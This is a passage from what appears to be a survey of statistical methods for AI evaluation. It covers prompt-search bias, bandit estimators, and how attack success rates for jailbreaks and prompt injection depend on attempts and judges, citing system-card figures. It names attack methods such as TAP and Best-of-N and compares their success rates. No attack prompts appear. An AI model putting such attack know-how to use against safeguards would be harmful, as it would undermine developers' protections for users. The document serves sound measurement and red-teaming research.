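The researchers calculate that the choice of test-writer accounts for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% combines the effects of particular pairings with chance, which can't be separated because each pairing was run only once. The test-writer's large share depends largely on GPT-5.5. Without the seven runs in which GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the test-writer accounts for 40% of the variation, the judge for 22%, and pairings and chance for 38%.

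So an empty cell in the coverage results may come from a weak test-writer as easily as from a safe model. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a score of zero for a capability in their own results "does not prove that the capability is safe".

### What a full grid leaves open

A full grid shows that a test reached every listed category, but not that the list is complete. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) searches for ways to fool models that grade reasoning steps, and it acknowledges this limit. Its grid has five kinds of edit at five strengths, and the paper applies its coverage figure only to those 25 cells, since they can't represent every way a piece of reasoning might be wrong.

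The weight given to each cell of a grid can also change the score of the same tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 507 kinds of attack, mostly from published security papers, into a grid of four targets by six techniques. Three well-known benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. When each cell is weighted by the number of attack kinds in it, the same benchmarks cover about 80%, because they test the areas that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the higher one treats research attention as a measure of importance. But counting cells equally is also a choice of weights, and neither figure accounts for how often an attack occurs or how much harm it does.

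Their grid also has a misleading empty cell. Two of the benchmarks test whether instructions hidden in outside data can make a model leak information, but none of the 507 listed attacks is in that cell. Part of the difficulty is sorting the attacks, since a second language model that re-sorted 200 attacks chose the same cell for only 80.5% of them.

The tester's instructions limit coverage before any search begins. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They had the same attacking model follow each version to attack five target models, and got 20,812 usable results.

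The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as the target model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The effect of adding detail depended on the harm. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% with a broad description, 16.0% with a narrower one and 22.7% with a specific example. For physical harm, it fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the descriptions became more specific. Dividing a grid into finer cells can therefore change how many failures a test finds, even for the same model.

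Other results from this study are less certain. Instructions with examples led to more successes than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), and instructions with definitions of harm led to fewer (15.1% against 18.7%). But these features varied only between the five original texts, which differ in many other ways. The statistical model also has no term for differences between the 45 versions, so its very small p-values for instruction length probably overstate the evidence.

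Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured success rates rather than the number of distinct harms found. Their logical argument is stronger, since a test can't establish the absence of harms it wasn't designed to detect. A related study, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), reports that automated auditors can also be sensitive to the background material they receive, such as a codebase or records of the target model's earlier behaviour.

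Under strict conditions, statistics can help estimate what a test has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from how often they have seen the known ones, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies this idea to the theorems and diseases a language model knows. The simplest version, the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 100 randomly drawn failures fall into 20 kinds, 8 of which appear only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 8%. The method assumes random draws, but a learned selector returns to what has worked. Kinds seen only once can then become rare, which lowers the estimate even if most of the model's failures remain undiscovered. Even with random draws, the estimate covers only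 failures that the same prompts and judge could reveal.

The best argument for grids is that a stated grid makes some gaps visible. Iyer and colleagues found that none of six public benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, for example by running up its costs. This omission appears as an empty row in the grid, but is not visible in a single success rate. A grid is most useful for finding gaps if its authors publish the number of attempts and successes in every cell, along with the instructions and the test-writing model. Readers can then distinguish a cell with no failures in 200 attempts from one that nobody tested, and other teams can add missing rows.

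## What score can be reported after a search over prompts

After a bandit searches a pool of templates, the evaluator has a score for the winning template, an average for each of the others, and an overall success rate. The winning score tends to be too high and the other averages too low. The overall rate accurately describes the search, but not any mix of prompts that the evaluator chose in advance.

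### The winner's score is too high

Suppose ten templates each have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tests each one on its own set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is about

70 + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77%.

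On new questions, the winner would score 70% like the others. This upward bias is the winner's curse.

The bias is smaller if all ten templates are tested on the same 100 questions, because an easy set of questions then raises every score, not just the winner's. If the scores of every pair of templates have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it falls from 7 points to 5 when ρ = 0.5 and to about 2 when ρ = 0.9. Halving the bias by adding questions requires four times as many questions. The bias is also smaller if one template is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides the winner.

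Model leaderboards have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%, which was an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

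Their correction repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks (268 of the 500), ranks all entries on it, and records how far the winner's score on the small set exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess, multiplied by √(268/500), estimates the bias. Each draw keeps all entries' results on a task together, so the method accounts for the entries being scored on the same tasks. In a check that picked winners on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator who has run every template on every question could use the same method, but a bandit doesn't collect complete data.

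Prompt searches often use far fewer questions than a leaderboard and reuse them many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, with 16 validation questions.

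| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

A search can produce a large real gain even when its score is biased, as GEPA did on TREC. On Banking77, however, nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

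How to correct a winning score depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error relative to the chosen option's true value from the error relative to the best option's true value. Suppose the winning template scores 77%, its true accuracy is 70%, and the best template in the pool has a true accuracy of 72%. The score is 7 points too high as an estimate of the chosen template's accuracy, but only 5 points too high as an estimate of the best template's accuracy. The 2-point difference between the templates' true accuracies is the regret. An evaluator who publishes the template along with its score should correct for the 7-point error.

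### Abandoned templates look worse than they are

Now suppose a template is right half the time. The selector tries it once, drops it if the answer is wrong, and otherwise tries it once more. Half the time the record ends with an average of 0. In the other half, the second answer makes the average either 1 or 0.5, which is 0.75 in expectation. The expected average is therefore

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375,

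although the true rate is 0.5. The selector corrects good luck by testing again, but bad luck stays in the record.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), Nie, Tian and colleagues proved that many bandit rules make an arm's average too low in expectation. Their theorem covers any rule under which a higher average never makes an arm less likely to be picked and an arm's results don't affect the choice among the others. If the number of trials is fixed, such a rule never makes an arm's average too high in expectation, and makes it too low whenever the number of times the arm is tried depends on the arm's own results. Greedy rules, ε-greedy rules and Thompson sampling all qualify, as does a version of UCB. In simulations, the best arm's bias soon faded under UCB, which keeps returning to that arm, but not under a purely greedy rule, which can abandon it for good. *Are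 sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) also found a downward bias for all three arms in 10,000 simulated runs of 200 trials.

The fixed number of trials matters because stopping at a template's first success raises its expected average above its true success rate. With at most two attempts, for example, a template with a true rate of 0.5 has an expected average of 0.625.

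The downward bias doesn't cancel the winner's curse. Suppose two templates are each right half the time, and the selector tries each once, then gives a third trial to the one with the better result, or to the first if they tie. Each template's expected average is 0.4375, but the expected value of the higher average is 0.6875. A report that gives the winner's score and the losers' averages will therefore tend to exaggerate the gap between them.

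### The pooled success rate depends on the search

Suppose model X is right 80% of the time with template A and 40% with template B. If a bandit uses A for 80 of its first 100 trials, the pooled success rate is 72%. After 1,000 trials, 970 of them with A, the pooled rate is 78.8%, even though the model and the templates haven't changed.

Pooled rates can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model Y is right 80% of the time with A and 75% with B. These rates are hard to tell apart, so the bandit might give A only 60% of the trials, which gives a pooled rate of 78%. Model X appears slightly better, even though it averages 60% over the two templates and Y averages 77.5%. More trials wouldn't fix this, because both pooled rates move toward 80% as the bandit learns. The pooled rate is meaningful only if the evaluator wants to know how well this search performs with this budget.

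### Fresh questions and a random share of the budget

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to test the chosen template on questions that played no part in the search. This score is unbiased, but it can be imprecise. For a template with 70% accuracy, 100 fresh questions give a standard error of 4.6 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 525 questions. Hu and Tang scored both the starting and the current instruction on 64 fresh questions, which took 128 calls, a tenth of their search budget. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. The questions can serve this purpose only once, because an evaluator who resumes the search after a disappointing result has used them for selection.

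Testing the winner on fresh questions measures only that template. To measure the others too, the evaluator can reserve part of the budget for templates picked at random, regardless of earlier results. With 1,000 calls and ten templates, reserving 200 calls gives each template about 20 trials and leaves 800 calls for the search. The standard error is then about 10 points for a single template but only about 3 for the average over the pool. The ε-greedy rule already makes random picks, so an evaluator who keeps ε constant only needs to log which picks were random and average those separately.

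*An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) develops this idea by mixing a bandit's choices with random choices made at fixed probabilities. With nearly any bandit algorithm, the resulting intervals for the difference between two arms are valid in large samples and keep narrowing as data accumulate.

### Weighting by the probability of selection

Weighting can use all the data, including the picks that depended on earlier results. Let e_t(w) be the probability, just before trial t, that the selector picks template w, and let Y_t be the reward. The inverse-probability estimate of the template's success rate is

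(1/T) · Σ Y_t / e_t(w),

where the sum covers only the trials that used w and T counts all trials. A success that had a 10% chance of being observed counts ten times, which makes up for the trials the selector didn't run.

To see the cost, change the earlier example so that after a wrong first answer the selector tries the template again with probability 0.1 instead of dropping it. If the first answer is right, the estimate is 0.75 on average. If it is wrong, the estimate is 0 in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the selector tries again and gets a right answer, and the estimate is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5, a success rate of 500%. The overall expectation is

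0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.5,

which is correct, but only because a rare, absurd estimate balances many low ones.

An augmented version is less erratic. In the formula from *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026), a trial that used the template contributes Y_t/e_t + (1 − 1/e_t) · m and any other trial contributes m, where m is a prediction of the reward based on earlier trials. With m = 0.5, the estimate in the example falls from 500% to 275%. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, also weight the trials, typically giving less weight to those in which the template was unlikely to be picked. Under their conditions, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so the usual confidence interval works.

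These methods need selection probabilities that are known and never zero, which rules out some of the algorithms in earlier sections. The results so far fully determine UCB1's next template, so every other template has probability zero. Methods that eliminate templates also give the eliminated ones probability zero. Thompson sampling qualifies, since simulating its draws gives the probabilities. ε-greedy also qualifies, but with ten templates and ε = 0.1, it selects each template behind the leader with probability 0.01, so each success of such a template is counted 100 times.

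An evaluator can also use weighting to report the success rate for a mix of templates fixed in advance, instead of the pooled success rate. For an even mix of ten templates, the evaluator multiplies the reward from each trial t by 0.1/e_t, where e_t is the selector's probability of picking the template it used in that trial, and averages the results over all trials.

### Intervals that allow for the search

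An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the sample size beforehand. Someone who watches a bandit run and stops when the result looks convincing breaks this assumption. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) provides confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator looks and whenever the test stops. They also apply to policies other than the one that collected the data. These intervals are wider than an ordinary interval at any single sample size.

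Choosing the highest-scoring prompt also biases its score upward, so the ordinary confidence interval is centred too high. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 equally good prompts with 500 questions. The winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time and otherwise lay entirely above it.

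*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) aims for an interval that contains the true value of whichever option wins, with at least the stated probability. The crudest way to get one is to widen all the intervals until they are likely to all contain their true values. For ten templates with 100 questions each, a 99.5% interval for every template guarantees at least 95% coverage for the winner, but widens the margin of error from about 9 points to 13. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals than earlier methods by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the selection, so the evaluator may occasionally choose a template that scored slightly below the best.

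### SIREN: scoring the whole tuning procedure

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different quantity to report. Instead of the accuracy of one winning prompt, they consider the accuracy an evaluator can expect from the complete procedure of tuning a prompt with a given budget and then deploying it. Write D for the development questions, B for the budget, â(B; D) for the prompt that the tuner returns, and μ(W, a) for the expected score of prompt a on question W. The target is

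θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))],

where the average runs over new questions, new development sets and the tuner's own randomness. It answers the question of a developer who is deciding whether to pay for tuning at all.

Their method, SIREN, takes over after the tuner has finished:

1. It freezes the shortlist of prompts that the tuner kept, and takes a pool of questions that the tuner never used.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
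3. It computes each prompt's accuracy s_k on the scoring half and converts these accuracies to softmax weights, q_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ). The main experiments use τ = 1.
4. It averages the prompts' accuracies on the held-out half, using those weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

SIREN then computes a confidence interval with a bootstrap that doesn't require running the tuner again. A question can affect the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half, and through the weights when it is in the scoring half. SIREN adds up both effects for each question, subtracts the average of these sums from each one, and multiplies each result by a random draw from a normal distribution. It then totals the products. It repeats the draws 2,000 times and uses the spread of the totals to set the interval. SIREN uses the same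 draws for every model and budget, so the intervals also work for comparisons between them.

The smooth weights make this calculation possible. When two prompts are almost tied, a rule that always picks the higher-scoring one can switch its choice because of a single question. In a simulation with near ties, nominal 95% intervals for such a rule had coverage as low as 89.8%, while coverage for the softmax rule stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

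### What SIREN found on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They used two tuners, random search and DSPy, with four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, for a total of 176 combinations. The table compares SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the highest score on the evaluation pool. The reference is the expected score under SIREN's weighting rule. A verdict on whether tuning beat the default prompt counts as correct if it matches the reference.

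| Subject and tuner | Highest score minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Correct verdicts, highest score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

With its default prompt, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on the mathematics questions. After tuning with DSPy and 1.5 million tokens, the best prompt scored 21.4%, an apparent gain. But SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which matched the reference and implies a slight loss.

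Most of the difference in these results arises because the best prompt really is better than the average one, so they are weaker evidence of a winner's curse than they appear. With τ = 1 and accuracies between 0 and 1, SIREN's softmax weights are almost equal. If one prompt in a shortlist of ten scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best one gets a weight of 10.9%. SIREN then reports about 31%, close to what a developer would get on average by drawing a prompt from the shortlist at random.

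An appendix to the paper separates the two effects by measuring each method's error against the expected result of its own rule. By that measure, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both gave the correct verdict in 165 of the 176 combinations. So the winner's curse here was probably only about 0.2 points, and the rest of the 1.85-point average difference came from comparing the best prompt with a nearly even mix. For Yi-1.5, a developer who deployed the single best prompt may well have gained from tuning.

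A smaller τ would bring SIREN closer to what developers do. At τ = 0.01, a prompt with a lead of 10 points gets almost all the weight. But the rule then behaves more like choosing a single prompt, and the theory behind the intervals becomes less reliable near ties.

SIREN's guarantees also hold only for the shortlist from one completed search, whereas θ(B) averages over many searches. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues reran a tuner on five development sets with two random seeds each. The expected score of SIREN's rule for one fixed run was 0.47 points below the average score of the prompts the tuner returned, with a 95% interval from −2.98 to 1.89. This interval is too wide to show that the two agree to within a point. An evaluator who wants θ(B) still has to run the tuner repeatedly.

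### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

Even if the score for a tuned prompt is unbiased, leaderboard designers still have to decide whether to use tuned prompts. Most leaderboards give every model the same prompt, which may suit some models better than others.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that a company choosing a model should compare tuned scores, because companies usually adapt the prompt to the model they use. They optimised the instructions for five models from 2024 on eight datasets, five of them internal to the software company SAP. The average rank correlation between the default and tuned rankings (Kendall's τ, unrelated to SIREN's τ) was only 0.23, so roughly 62% of model pairs kept their order. The best model on GSM8K changed. But they ran each optimisation only once, so some of the reordering could be chance,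 especially between models with similar scores.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) reran part of HELM, Stanford's public benchmark suite, with six models and seven benchmarks. They compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives, including a request for step-by-step reasoning and prompts from two automatic optimisers. Using each model's best result changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to 0.6 points ahead. The optimisers never used the test questions, but picking the best method by its test score still inflates that score slightly, which is the winner's curse again. The margins of error are around 3 points, so the 13-point deficit really did disappear, but the 0.6-point lead means little.

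The averages over all seven benchmarks are much more stable.

| Model | HELM's standard prompt | Step-by-step prompt for every model | Best average of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

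The six models rank in the same order in every column. HELM's standard prompt understated the scores of most models, probably because it doesn't ask for reasoning, which o3 Mini does anyway. But using one better prompt for all six models recovered nearly all of the gain, and tuning the prompt for each model added at most 1.4 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against HELM's standard prompt than against fixed prompts in general.

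Prompt optimisation can also change the ranking of more recent models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers eight models and 141 optimisation runs. On its chess puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored lower than GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor before optimisation and higher than both afterwards.

The main objection to tuned scores is that they depend on who did the tuning and how hard they tried. *One prompt is not enough* simulated a leaderboard of embedding models on which one contributor picks its best prompts and everyone else keeps the defaults. This changed the rankings. Others doubt that prompts have much effect on how models compare overall. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several prompts of varying detail. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about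 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved several places, but these were in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to move a model that far.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides want to estimate different quantities. Mizrahi and colleagues pointed out that the right score depends on how the model will be used. A leaderboard can serve both sides by publishing two scores for each model, one under a sensible common prompt and one after tuning, with the same optimiser, development questions and budget for every model and fresh questions for the final measurement. The way the budget is set can still favour some models. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much per call as the two models it overtook, so equalising spending instead of calls would give it about ten times as many trials as either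 of them.

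## When safety scores can be compared, and what they measure

Fresh questions and equal budgets remove the bias that a search adds to a score, but two models' safety scores can still measure different things. A model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% may be less safe than one with 30% if the testers made fewer attempts on it, or if the judge missed more of its harmful responses.

### Two conditions for a comparison

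Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, set out when a comparison of ASRs is meaningful. Their argument has five steps:

1. An ASR describes one set of attempts. The claim that model X is safer than model Y goes beyond those attempts, so the ASR can serve only as an estimate of something more general.
2. Three choices define that estimand. The success criteria state which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution states which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions cover the attacker's access, information and resources. How testers combine attempts also matters, for example whether one success in 50 tries counts as a success.
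3. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if comparing their estimands would. A medical trial that set two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had.
4. Each ASR must also be a valid measurement of its estimand. The test requests have to represent the goals, and the judge has to apply the success criteria correctly.
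5. If either condition fails, a difference between two ASRs is poor evidence of a difference in safety, and a larger sample doesn't help.

The test requests can fail the fourth step before any model answers them. One well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no provider's policy forbids answering. An earlier study used this set to conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in the category of political activities, with success rates above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed.

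### One response or the best of 49

A published comparison of two attack methods shows how the third step fails. The first method scored 89% on Llama 2 13B and the second scored 31%, but the first needed only one success among 392 responses to each request, while the second had a single response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time will almost always succeed at least once in 392 tries.

The first method varied the target model's sampling settings, such as the temperature. To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of 49 settings, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. About 20% of individual responses succeeded under all settings except the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature.

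Both results can be true because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests, as the erratic model in the Access@5 example spread its correct answers over more questions than the steady one did. A request that succeeds 4% of the time adds little to the single-response rate, but it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

Trying several templates has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three templates on two small models. With Mistral-7B, the best single template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. With Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 93%.

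### When every model gets a different test

The framework can accommodate comparisons between models even when a selector learns from each model's responses and so sends them different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack method as a process that may use the target model while it constructs its prompts. The conditions can therefore specify the whole procedure: the pool of strategies, the selection rule, the budget and the judge that supplies the reward. The estimand is then the chance that this procedure succeeds on a goal drawn from the distribution, and the same definition can apply to two models that have no prompts in common.

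Defenders of adaptive tests also argue that real attackers try another approach when one fails, so a fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

The two kinds of test can rank models differently, and both rankings can be right. Suppose model X fails 30% of the time under one strategy and 5% of the time under nine others, while model Y fails 20% of the time under all ten. Testing with an equal mix of strategies gives a failure rate of 7.5% for X and 20% for Y. Testing with only the most effective strategy gives 30% for X and 20% for Y. X is therefore safer when users happen on strategies at random, but Y is safer against someone who searches well.

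The adaptive score is reliable only if the selector searches well. A few early failures can make a selector neglect the most dangerous strategy, as with Red-Bandit's ε-greedy rule. X may then score about 5%, and a reader couldn't tell whether X was safe or the search had failed. A fixed procedure can also search better on some models than on others, for instance if its developers tuned it on one model family. The claim that adaptive testers resemble real adversaries therefore supports the score only for adversaries whose skill, access and patience are similar to the tester's.

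### From 4.7% to 63% in 100 attempts

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, received three quite different scores for resisting the same set of prompt injections, depending on the number of attempts. Prompt injections are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In the model's system card, which describes its tests before release, Anthropic plots results for the same numbers of attempts and explains that the benchmark uses a fixed pool of attacks that had worked on several models.

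If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − 0.953^k, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The actual rate rises much more slowly. The figures for two rival models, which the software developer Simon Willison transcribed from Anthropic's announcement, show the same pattern.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, if independent | 100 attempts | 100, if independent |
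|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

The likely reason is that test cases differ in difficulty. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy cases and then mostly fail on the hard ones. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This is a convex function of p, so variation in p between cases lowers the average chance of at least one success.

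A simple mixture fits the results for Opus 4.5. If 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% never succeed, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The same kind of mixture fits the other two models badly, since it predicts about 70% after ten attempts for both, so their cases probably vary more gradually in difficulty. Three numbers can't identify the true distribution for any of the models, but extrapolation depends on it. If the mixture is right, a thousand attempts against Opus 4.5 would still succeed on only 63% of cases, whereas with a gradual spread of difficulty the rate would keep rising.

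Other tests of the same model gave very different numbers.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | cases that fail within 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Adaptive attacker, coding | success with 1 or 200 attempts | 0.3%, 10.0% |
| Adaptive attacker, computer use | success with 1 or 200 attempts | 0%, 0% |
| Adaptive attacker, web browser | share of all attacks the model encountered | 8.0% |

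The coding and computer-use results are for "extended thinking", a setting in which the model reasons before it answers. Without it, the computer-use rate after 200 attempts was 28.6%. The browser figure comes from a separate Anthropic page. That test allowed 100 attempts per environment, but its percentage is a share of attacks, so it can't be compared with a rate after 100 attempts.

These numbers are easy to mix up. A VentureBeat article reported 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as results of the adaptive coding test, but the system card gives 0.3% and 10.0% for that test. The article correctly warns that different developers' rates don't measure the same thing.

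### What system cards report in 2026

For each adaptive test, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker, a Gray Swan tool called Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights, and gets 200 attempts per scenario. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows how many scenarios would have at least one success if all were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent.

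| Test (with thinking, no extra safeguards) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that failed | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |

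Opus 5 has nearly the same share of successful attempts in coding and in computer use, but the successes are more concentrated in computer use. All of the roughly 15 successes there came from one scenario, which the developers could study and perhaps repair, while the roughly 45 in coding were spread over 13 scenarios. The share of successful attempts can also fall while the number of failed scenarios rises. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test, the share fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of failed scenarios rose from seven to eight.

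With so few scenarios, percentages look more precise than they are. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at first and 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. If that test also had 14 scenarios, 78.6% would be 11 of them, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 95%.

The Opus 5 card calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker can train on the test scenarios and try many times. Most real attackers don't know the details of the system they target, and repeated attempts raise their risk of detection, so the scores probably overstate how often they would succeed. A better search could still find more successful attacks, so the scores are not an upper limit for every attacker.

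The coding results for the two models also may not be directly comparable. Shade learned on "a previous set of models" and then attacked the newer ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacks were fitted to it but not to Opus 5, and part of the drop from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 could come from the test. Anthropic raises the same concern about another benchmark, whose 1,130 attacks came from a public competition. It warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was one of the competition's targets.

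On the competition benchmark, the card also compares one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded 3.1% of the time, with 15 attempts against Opus 5, which succeeded 2.0% of the time. These are different estimands, but the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 must still be below 3.1%, because 15 attempts can't succeed less often than one. It was 0.2%. The third step of the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues therefore allows some mismatched comparisons, if the mismatch favours the model that scores worse.

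OpenAI's own tests rank its models in the reverse order of the competition benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, injections hidden in outside material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. In Anthropic's card, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Both results could be right, because the attacks and environments differed and OpenAI updated its figures after Anthropic's card came out. Still, a buyer who read only one set of results would choose a different model depending on which one it was.

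In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI describes two kinds of automated test. Regression tests repeat attacks found in earlier testing periods, and new rounds use the company's latest automated attackers. Regression scores can be compared over time, but a developer can train a model to resist those particular attacks. New rounds are harder to prepare for, but if the attackers improve between models, a more resistant model may score no better than the previous one.

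### Eleven methods with the same number of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) compared 11 attack methods at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Every response counts as a call, including refusals and responses that a method uses to warm up. Three methods have only five to eight fixed templates and stop when those run out. The table shows the other eight with up to 100 calls per request. The percentages are averages over five target models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

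| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 78.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 60.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 39.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 77.2% |
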